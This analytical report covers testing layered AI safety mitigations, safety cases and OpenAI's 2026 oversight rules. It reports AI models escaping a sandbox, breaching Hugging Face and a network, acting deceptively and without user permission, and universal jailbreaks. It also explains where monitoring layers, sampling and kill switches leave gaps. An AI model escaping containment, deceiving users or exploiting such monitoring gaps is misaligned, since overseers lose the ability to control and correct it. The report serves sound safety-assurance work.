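The retailer's target of one breach in 1,000 attempts is far less strict. At 11 attempts a day, that is about one breach every three months. A test copy of the agent can go through 3,000 attempts in days. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that testing for a failure rate of one in 1,000 might seem feasible, but warn that making the test statistically valid is very demanding.

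### Testing the parts or the whole stack

Multiplying failure rates is attractive partly because it requires fewer test attempts. Suppose a developer wants to show that two mitigations fail together on no more than one attempt in 10,000. Testing each one to a failure rate of 0.01 takes 300 attempts per mitigation, while testing the pair together to 0.0001 takes 30,000. With four mitigations, each tested to 0.1, only 29 attempts per mitigation would appear to be enough.

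The entire saving comes from assuming independence. Without that assumption, 300 attempts per mitigation support a limit of only 0.01 for the pair, which is the limit for the better of the two.

The developer could try to show independence by testing the second mitigation on 300 attempts that got past the first. But if the first misses one attempt in 100, finding those 300 takes about 30,000 attempts, which is no fewer than testing the two mitigations together would take.

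Butler and Finelli make this argument in general terms. The rate at which components fail together adds directly to the system's failure rate, so engineers have to measure it and keep it as low as the target for the whole system. In their example, three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

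Independence is practical to test when mitigations are weaker. If the retailer's training and judge each fail on 10% of attempts and are independent, they should fail together about 10 times in 1,000 attempts. The retailer's rule allows up to twice the independent rate, so 12 or fewer joint failures would show with 95% confidence that the pair meets it. An independent pair would pass about four times in five. A developer can run this test in a day or two, but if each mitigation failed on only 1% of attempts, the developer would have little reason to test independence rather than the whole stack.

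### What counts as a separate attempt?

The 3/p rule assumes that the attempts are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the tester can recognise a failure. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI mitigations.

Suppose the retailer writes ten different attack messages and runs each one 300 times. It may learn little more from the 3,000 results than from running each message once. If the stack always stops 99% of possible messages and always fails on the other 1%, there is a 90% chance that all ten messages belong to the first group. The stack would then block all 3,000 attempts even though its breach rate is ten times the limit.

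Repeated runs do measure how reliably a model handles one particular message. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran each prompt in a calibration set 100 times at several temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, where the model should nearly always choose the most likely word, it still gave unsafe or otherwise unacceptable answers 5.5% of the time, and at a temperature of 1 it did so 7.6% of the time. Testers who run each prompt only once or a few times can easily miss such failures. Broadwater treats every run as an independent trial, which is reasonable for a single prompt, but says the calibration results do not estimate risk across all prompts.

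A developer therefore has to sample many messages and many answers to each message. Sampling the answers is becoming easier. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines ways of steering a model with statistical methods for rare events to estimate how often the model gives a harmful answer to a given message, without waiting for enough harmful answers to turn up by chance. The retailer would still have the harder problem of choosing the messages.

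The choice matters because a small change in the mix can turn a pass into a failure. Take the earlier example in which each mitigation fails on 5% of easy attempts and 30% of hard ones. If one attempt in 200 is hard, the stack breaches the two-of-four criterion on 0.09% of attempts, just within the limit. If one in 20 is hard, the rate is 0.46%. For the retailer, that is the difference between 5 and 50 hard attempts in 90 days, and one determined attacker could easily make the extra 45. The retailer can guard against this by running 3,000 attempts of each type separately. If the stack passes on every type, the limit holds for any mix of them, though this doesn't cover a type that nobody thought of.

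Someone then has to grade the results. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that fast computers had made huge simulated tests possible, which made doubts about the test equipment and the grading more important. If the retailer's grader overlooks half of all breaches, 3,000 clean results support a limit of two in 1,000 instead of one in 1,000. An AI grader is a particular worry because it may overlook the same actions as the AI judge, just as Yang's judges missed many of the same cases. For mass leaks, the retailer can avoid this by counting the records that left the database.

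Attackers are the most serious problem because they don't choose messages at random. Once they start reusing a message that works, the failure rate is close to 100%, whatever rate the test measured. One answer is for the retailer to count a skilled team's week-long campaign against the stack as a single attempt. By the same arithmetic as before, 29 such campaigns, all of them unsuccessful, would support the claim that the next team of similar skill has less than a one in ten chance of getting through in a week. The test is expensive for such a modest claim, and the claim holds only if the teams did not all try the same tricks.

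### Three agents and nine substances

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tried to establish how reliable a whole AI system is from tests of its parts. Their system reads the European Chemicals Agency's web page on a substance and returns the official hazard warnings. Three agents, each built on a different model, read the same page, and the system keeps every warning that at least two of them report. An agent's answer counted as correct only if its list of warnings matched the agency's exactly.

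Each agent processed nine substances ten times, which made 270 calls. Three of these failed because of server errors and did not count. The researchers then estimated a range for each agent's failure rate, assuming that four-fifths of the substances in use would have more than one warning. From the agents' ranges they calculated a range for the vote, and compared it with the votes they observed:

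| | Failures in the test | Range if each run counts | Range if each substance counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 34% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8% to 13% | 12% to 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 34% to 38% | 33% to 56% |
| Vote, calculated | – | 3.6% to 6.2% | 5% to 41% |
| Vote, observed | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% | 0.4% to 32% |

The vote was much better than the weakest agent but not clearly better than the best one. The best agent seems to have a slight advantage over the vote if every run counts as a separate test, but the runs were not separate tests. All seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and all 30 of Qwen's came from three. The effective number of tests was between 9 and 267, and the pattern of failures suggests it was near the bottom of that range.

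When the researchers counted each substance only once, the ranges for the vote and the best agent overlapped almost completely, so they could not tell which performed better. The ranges reflect how much the estimate changes with the starting assumptions, but not chance variation in which substances were sampled.

The study also shows that a small test provides little evidence about independence. Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, though if their failures were independent, both should have failed on about three of the runs. This is weak evidence that they complement each other. Gemini failed on one of the seven substances with several warnings and Qwen on three, so the probability of no overlap by chance was four in seven.

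The vote itself went wrong only once. A server error removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining agents had to agree, and one of them had omitted a warning. The researchers had left this cause of failure out of their calculation. The retailer should test what its stack does when one mitigation doesn't respond. The voting step also limits the reliability of the whole system, as any shared component does. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if it failed 5% of the time, most of the vote's advantage over the middle agent would disappear.

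They conclude that more agents make a reliability claim easier to defend, without necessarily making the system more reliable. The first part of that conclusion is generous in this case, since nine substances don't support much of a claim for either one agent or three. The method is more useful than the result because it shows a developer which missing evidence makes the range so wide.

### Where should the trust go?

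Bloomfield and Rushby would rather not rely on the AI, so they favour something close to a control argument over a trustworthiness argument. They assume as little as possible about the AI and surround it with simpler components called guards, some of which engineers can check by conventional methods. They compare fixing a model's problems by adjusting the same model to a fox guarding the henhouse, and they say random testing and red-teaming give "very low confidence".

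A guard works best where checking a result is easier than producing it. The retailer's agent is a good candidate because writing a helpful reply to an angry customer takes a language model, but counting the records in an outgoing message does not. Other guards need AI themselves. For example, a program that stops a self-driving car from hitting cyclists has to be able to recognise them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and suggest putting further, simpler guards around such components.

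The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), a notice about its report on AI guardrails, questions whether the popular idea of a guardrail is too simple. It looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks of AI, especially general-purpose models. A certifier who took this approach would ask what each risk control must do and what evidence shows that it does so, rather than try to certify the model as safe in general.

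Others see more value in testing the AI directly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that a clean result is informative even when it falls short of certification, because it gives an upper bound that a laboratory can calculate from existing data. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea that testing stops being useful at some fixed reliability. They say they never set such a limit, although readers often attribute one to their 1993 paper, at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. How much a developer can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, take a middle position. They think combining extensions to conventional methods may partly close the gap between AI systems and conventional ones.

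These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different target failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby class a failure rate of one in 1,000 as weak assurance. That is roughly what the retailer is asking for, and careful testing can demonstrate it. If a leak were serious enough to require a rate of one in a million, the retailer would need three million varied attempts without a failure, all correctly graded, after every update. At that level, the only realistic option is a simple guard that people can inspect. Its weak point would be the same as in aviation, where people may fail to write down the right requirement.

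### What the retailer can show for each mitigation

The calculations for the retailer's stack assumed that each mitigation fails on 10% of attempts. Tests can support that figure for all four mitigations, with different restrictions.

The fixed rules and the sandbox can meet the same standard as other safety software. The retailer can specify exactly what they should do with bulk exports, have an engineer read the code and the network settings, and run 3,000 varied tool calls against them in an afternoon. If no bulk export gets through, the retailer can claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 for bulk exports. It should run the tests on the live settings and repeat them after any change to those settings.

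The retailer can't gain any confidence in the AI judge by inspecting it, so its claim has to rest on tests alone. If the judge misses no more than 20 of 300 different attempts of one type, the retailer can claim with 95% confidence that it misses less than 10% of such attempts. Testing five types takes 1,500 tests for every new model version. The results are little evidence of how the judge would handle a sixth type that an attacker invents.

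The agent's training to stay in scope needs the same tests when an outsider's message starts the attempt. When the agent starts it, there is no list of demands to test against, but the retailer can still learn from ordinary use. If the agent makes 600,000 tool calls in a month and none is out of scope, it probably makes fewer than one such call in 200,000, as long as the calls are varied enough to count separately. The retailer can use that rate to estimate how rarely the other mitigations will have to act, but not as evidence that the training would hold on the next attempt.

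Monitoring is the easiest mitigation to specify, because a person either shuts the agent down within 30 minutes or doesn't, but it is the slowest to test. Each test is a drill that takes up someone's time, and 29 successful drills are needed to support a failure rate below 10%. The retailer could hold an unannounced drill every three days during the deployment window, at all hours. To support a rate below 1%, it would need about three a day, and staff would soon come to expect them.

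The retailer can test the two-of-four criterion itself even though it cannot ask its staff to respond to all 3,000 test attempts. It can run every attempt through the training, the judge and the rules, and run a staff drill only when exactly one of the three holds, because the result depends on the staff only in those cases. If each mitigation fails on 10% of attempts and the failures are independent, that happens about 81 times, or roughly once a day for 90 days. The staff would fail on about eight of these. On another three attempts, none of the three automatic mitigations would hold. The retailer should therefore expect about 11 breaches, but it can accept almost none. For an even chance of completing the test without a breach, each mitigation would have to fail on only about 4% of attempts.

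Better rules alone will not fix this. The criterion also requires one of the other three mitigations to hold, and all three would fail together on one attempt in 1,000 even if the rules never failed. The retailer can make a stronger claim about mass leaks than about breaches. A mass leak requires every mitigation to fail, so it can't happen more often than the rules fail, and the retailer can show a failure rate below one in 1,000 for the rules without assuming anything about independence or the AI.

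## How far do existing AI safety cases and company rules go?

The retailer's safety case specifies how many mitigations must hold, by when and over what period, and what they may share. The rules OpenAI published in 2026 and a detailed public example of a safety case for AI safeguards cover only parts of this. They name the mitigations and give some time limits, but they define success as a low enough overall risk or as protections that reviewers judge sufficient, without specifying how many mitigations must hold on a demand.

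### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer's top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more expected harm than a limit, T, which could be measured in deaths or dollars per year. The paper gives no figure for T, so each developer has to derive one from its own definitions of high and low risk.

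The claim covers novices who work on an attempt for more than two weeks. Novices here are people with little experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has to argue separately that the assistant could not push the risk above T in any other way.

The imaginary developer has six kinds of protection:

- refusal training;
- identity checks on customers;
- classifiers on requests and answers;
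- account bans, with reports to the authorities in serious cases;
- rewards for people who report ways past the safeguards;
- daily updates that train the assistant and the classifiers on newly discovered methods.

These six protections would count as three mitigations in a k-of-n criterion, if the classifiers are treated as one. The rewards and updates do not count because they repair the other protections but cannot stop a request already under way. A ban does little if the user can open a new account a minute later, so bans and identity checks count as one mitigation. The daily updates make the assistant and the classifiers more alike, because both learn from the same list of known methods and may both miss a method that nobody has reported.

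### From hours of testing to expected harm

To estimate the risk, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the threat. Testers who are more capable on average than the novices then try to get useful answers to them. The developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long it takes.

The model's refusal training and the classifiers are both in place during this test, so the testers have to get past both at once. If the two tend to fail together, the results already reflect it, and the developer doesn't have to assume independence and multiply separate failure rates. The test comes close to measuring what Alotaibi and Ahmed call stack failure, but it gives the result in hours of effort.

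Account bans would interrupt the test, so the developer lets testers continue after they would have been banned and adds the time needed to replace the account to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Measuring this separately could understate the risk if the people who are best at getting past the classifiers are also the fastest at opening new accounts.

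The developer then converts hours into harm with an "uplift model":

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t.

The safeguards change only p(t). Suppose someone needs r answers and could get Q of them per day from an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the same person also needs E(r) days to evade them, so the same chance of success comes later:

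p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q)

where p₀ is the chance of success without safeguards and p₁ the chance with them. The assistant's contribution to the risk is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant at all. (The printed formula for the risk with no assistant uses the curve for the unprotected assistant. This looks like a slip, since Clymer and colleagues define a separate curve for that case.)

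Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose that 20 people a year make an attempt. With an unprotected assistant, 40% of them keep going for 60 days, and each person who does has a 10% chance of success, which gives 20 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.8 successes a year. The safeguards add 90 days, and only 5% of people persist for 150 days, so successes fall to 0.1 a year. If the same people would have had 0.06 successes a year without any assistant, the protected assistant adds 0.04. At $1 billion per success, that is $40 million a year in expected harm.

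The result depends heavily on how patient people are. If 8% of them would persist for 150 days, the assistant adds $100 million a year. Experts have to supply that estimate and many of the other inputs. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but warn that overcautious estimates could amount to "crying wolf".

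The retailer could use this method against outsiders who want its customer list, since they may give up if getting it takes too long. The method would not help with actions the agent starts on its own, because there is no outsider to discourage.

The main text of the misuse safety case contains no k-of-n criterion. If refusal training stopped working but the classifiers still slowed people down enough, the risk could stay below T and the claim would remain true. The developer's policies would not require it to repair the training until the estimated risk approached T. A criterion that required two mitigations to hold would reveal the problem earlier.

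### Planning for every safeguard to fail

Clymer and colleagues do not try to show that the safeguards fail independently. In one simulation, someone discovers a universal jailbreak, a single method that makes the assistant answer as if it had no safeguards, so they all fail at once. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to rise above T. The developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month of identifying the problem, so it has two months to identify it.

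This amounts to setting the beta factor to 1 and relying on response time instead of independence. That is sensible for slow harms, where people need months to complete an attempt. But the one-month limit is an arbitrary placeholder, and the three months depend on the assumption that the discovery does not change how many people make attempts. News of a working method could easily attract more people. The paper also recommends that developers practise their response before release, as the retailer does with its shutdown drills.

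The approach doesn't work for fast harms, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open. At 30 customers a minute, a mass leak at the retailer takes little more than half an hour. If the whole stack failed, nobody would have time to redesign it before the records leaked.

### OpenAI's rules for training

OpenAI also has to deal with fast harms, as the Hugging Face incident showed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) contains a rule that resembles the single-failure criterion. The company designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not alone give access to the internet. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, which reduces what ONR would call functional dependencies. The post contains no k-of-n criterion and no measurement of how often the safeguards fail together.

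The DNS misconfiguration in September gave a model limited internet access, but it may not have counted as a compromise under OpenAI's rule. The single-failure criterion for reactors is broader because it covers the failure of any one component.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment.

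Two of the guidelines could make mitigations more independent. OpenAI recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score its work. If the graders could see it, training might teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, and monitors that later read the reasoning could miss the same bad behaviour as the graders. OpenAI also recommends storing records of agents' activity in a form that nobody can edit, so that an agent that escapes its sandbox can't erase the evidence investigators need.

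IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes guidelines under which a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This works like a reactor's limiting condition for operation, because the run cannot continue without the human part of the monitoring. Under the guidelines, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, should also review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run.

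The veto is a k-of-n rule applied to people. With three reviewers, an unsafe run goes ahead only if all three fail to object. If each missed one problem in ten and they judged independently, they would all miss only one in 1,000. But if they all read the same safety case, the same omission may mislead them all. OpenAI could reduce this dependence by giving each reviewer some separate evidence, such as raw test results or records of recent alerts.

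The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that these practices would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but might still not be enough.

### Four layers of protection and four layers of monitoring

In a November 2026 account, OpenAI groups its protections into four layers: the model's alignment, sandboxing, system-level safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. These closely resemble the retailer's four mitigations. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before release. At each stage, the company evaluates "whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access".

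Two careful reviewers could disagree about what is sufficient. One might accept a well-behaved model in a good sandbox, while another might also require effective monitoring. A k-of-n criterion would settle this before the review. OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages, so it would need a separate criterion for each stage. For research, where it does not yet fully trust the model's alignment, it could require at least two of the other three layers to hold.

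In October, OpenAI had used the word "layer" differently. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with layers numbered 0 to 3. Diario TI's *OpenAI* explains what each one does:

- **Layer 0:** small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
- **Layer 1:** a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
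- **Layer 2:** an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code to check it.
- **Layer 3:** for sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the history with network records and decides whether to alert a person.

These four layers form a single mitigation. The later layers mostly examine what the earlier ones have flagged, so a problem that one layer dismisses usually doesn't reach the next. If three successive layers each recognised 90% of the real problems that reached them, only 0.9³ ≈ 73% would reach a person. The later layers save human effort by removing false alarms, but each one adds another chance of dismissing a real problem.

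NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes two ways OpenAI limits these losses. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that layer 0 clears to layer 1 anyway, and it skips layer 0 entirely for frontier training runs and internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The random sample can reveal a weakness in layer 0, but any particular action that layer 0 misses still has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample.

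### How quickly can OpenAI stop a model?

OpenAI's figures on speed come from several posts and measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | From a concern surfacing in the monitoring system to an alert | Target |
| 30 minutes | Time for staff to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity | Rule for staff |
| 30 minutes | Longest gap between checks on frontier training runs and internal Codex use | Planned |
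| 35 seconds | From an instruction to stop to the end of model output | Maximum stated by OpenAI |
| About 30 minutes | From the July sandbox escape to an alert | Replay |
| Over 30 hours | From that alert to the breach of Hugging Face | Replay |
| Within 15 minutes | From the September network breach to a flag | Observed once |
| 3 minutes | From that flag to the start of a person's review | Observed once |
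| 11 days | Halt in training and evaluation after the September breach | Observed |

OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the shortest figure. It describes a central system that can cut off a research job's access to AI models. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the delay comes from a cache that helps the system handle many requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

The 35 seconds cover only the last step. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the clock starts when Control Room receives the instruction, after someone or something has detected the problem and decided to act. OpenAI's limits allow up to 30 minutes each for a check, an alert and a decision, so about an hour and a half could pass before the clock starts. At the retailer, a leak would have reached about 2,700 customers by then, well over the retailer's threshold of 1,000.

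日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if the monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This removes the half-hour for a human decision, but the stop still depends on the monitoring detecting the connection.

Stopping the model's output may also fail to stop the harm. According to CIOL, the research program that was using the model may keep running after Control Room cuts off the model. If the retailer's agent had already started a program to copy the database, the copying could continue without further model output. The retailer's definition of "hold" would therefore have to cover the agent and anything it has started.

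If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models until it works again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already applied to frontier research and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. In effect, Control Room has a restoration time of zero, compared with the retailer's 24 hours. The rule protects against an outage, but a fault that made Control Room approve jobs it should reject could disable every safeguard that depends on it.

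OpenAI conducted the replay of the July incident itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The incident began in cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI ran without switching on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, so the original problem was missing monitoring, not a slow alert. A rule against running such evaluations without monitoring would have addressed that directly. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

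The September flag was one success in one attempt, which gives 95% confidence only that the monitoring fails less than 95% of the time. Even that assumes a fair sample, which this may not be, because a breach that the monitoring missed might never have been discovered.

After the September breach, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. Training resumed on 1 October. The halt shows that OpenAI was willing to accept a delay this time. A restoration time would be a stronger commitment because it would specify in advance when the company has to stop.

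### Other company frameworks and legal requirements

OpenAI's broader policies also leave much to judgement. Before deployment, its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes similar arrangements at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic committed to developing an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals "to acceptable levels", though it has since rewritten its policy. Google DeepMind's governance bodies were to review and approve a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. Provisions like these establish who decides, but an outside reviewer needs a more precise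 standard to check whether the decision was right.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act. It covers mitigation, incident response and model reporting, among other things. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines a systemic risk as one where a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Like the retailer's figure of 1,000 customers, this defines a measurable harm, but a success criterion would also need to state how reliably the mitigations must prevent it.

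In October 2026, three US government agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them. The agencies recommend that developers assess the risks before starting or resuming a run, build ways to stop agents quickly, hold drills and use outside auditors. They also recommend designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

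The agencies define a "near-miss" as an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident. Many breaches of the retailer's two-of-four criterion would qualify, since the harm didn't happen but few mitigations were left to prevent it. The practices cover a narrower set of events than the retailer's criterion, which includes both actions that result from an attacker's message and the agent's own departures from its task. The practices treat the first kind as "instructed", so they don't count it as a departure.

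Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. In December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They did not specify how to enforce this.

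For the first threshold, they want the proof to focus on how well people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models improve. If so, a failure rate measured on one model may be too low for the next. The thresholds would also be hard to apply across companies. OpenAI proposes to base them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories.

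### Are these really safety cases?

Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier AI developers have taken the name and basic idea of safety cases from older industries but left out much of the method. Developers justify using safety cases by pointing to industries such as nuclear power, where they are well established. That justification works only if developers also adopt those industries' techniques.

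In those industries, engineers start a safety case early in development and update it until the system goes out of service. They identify hazards, decide how to reduce each one, and revise those decisions as they learn more. Safety cases for frontier AI often focus on the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers make careful choices throughout development. The bird-strike test before release is only one part of the argument that an engine is safe.

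The criticism applies only partly to the misuse safety case. The developer keeps testing the safeguards after release, and Clymer and colleagues describe developing a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". But their argument starts with a finished model that has dangerous capabilities. Feakins and colleagues would also ask whether the developer could have limited those capabilities by training the model differently.

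OpenAI's rules fill some of this gap because they apply from training through release. OpenAI also recommends using performance reviews to hold senior managers accountable for safety cases and incident response. This fits Feakins and colleagues' argument that a safe organisation is likely to matter more as models become more capable.

Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning the arguments in safety cases into rigid standards, because a safety case should change with its system. Their objection would be a good reason not to require two of four mitigations from every AI developer. It applies less to a criterion that each developer derives for its own system and revises when the system changes. Reactor analysts work this way, and the retailer's claim expires whenever it adopts a new model version.

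Greenblatt, a researcher in AI alignment, has a more basic doubt about safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they can distort what people believe about the risks, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. For example, a team whose job is to argue that a model is safe may look less hard for evidence of danger.

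Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case brings together evidence about risks gathered throughout development. They think Greenblatt's criticism describes "paper safety", in which a safety case merely rubber-stamps a decision. This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't show that AI companies will use it well when they have commercial reasons to release a model.

OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. The company halted its training in September and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI's decisions suggest that unfavourable evidence can change what it does.

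Raj reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs a model as an agent. Six weeks earlier, the company had said it was still building towards safety cases. OpenAI may have learned to write them quickly, or the term may now cover much simpler documents. Outsiders would have to read some of the approved safety cases to find out.
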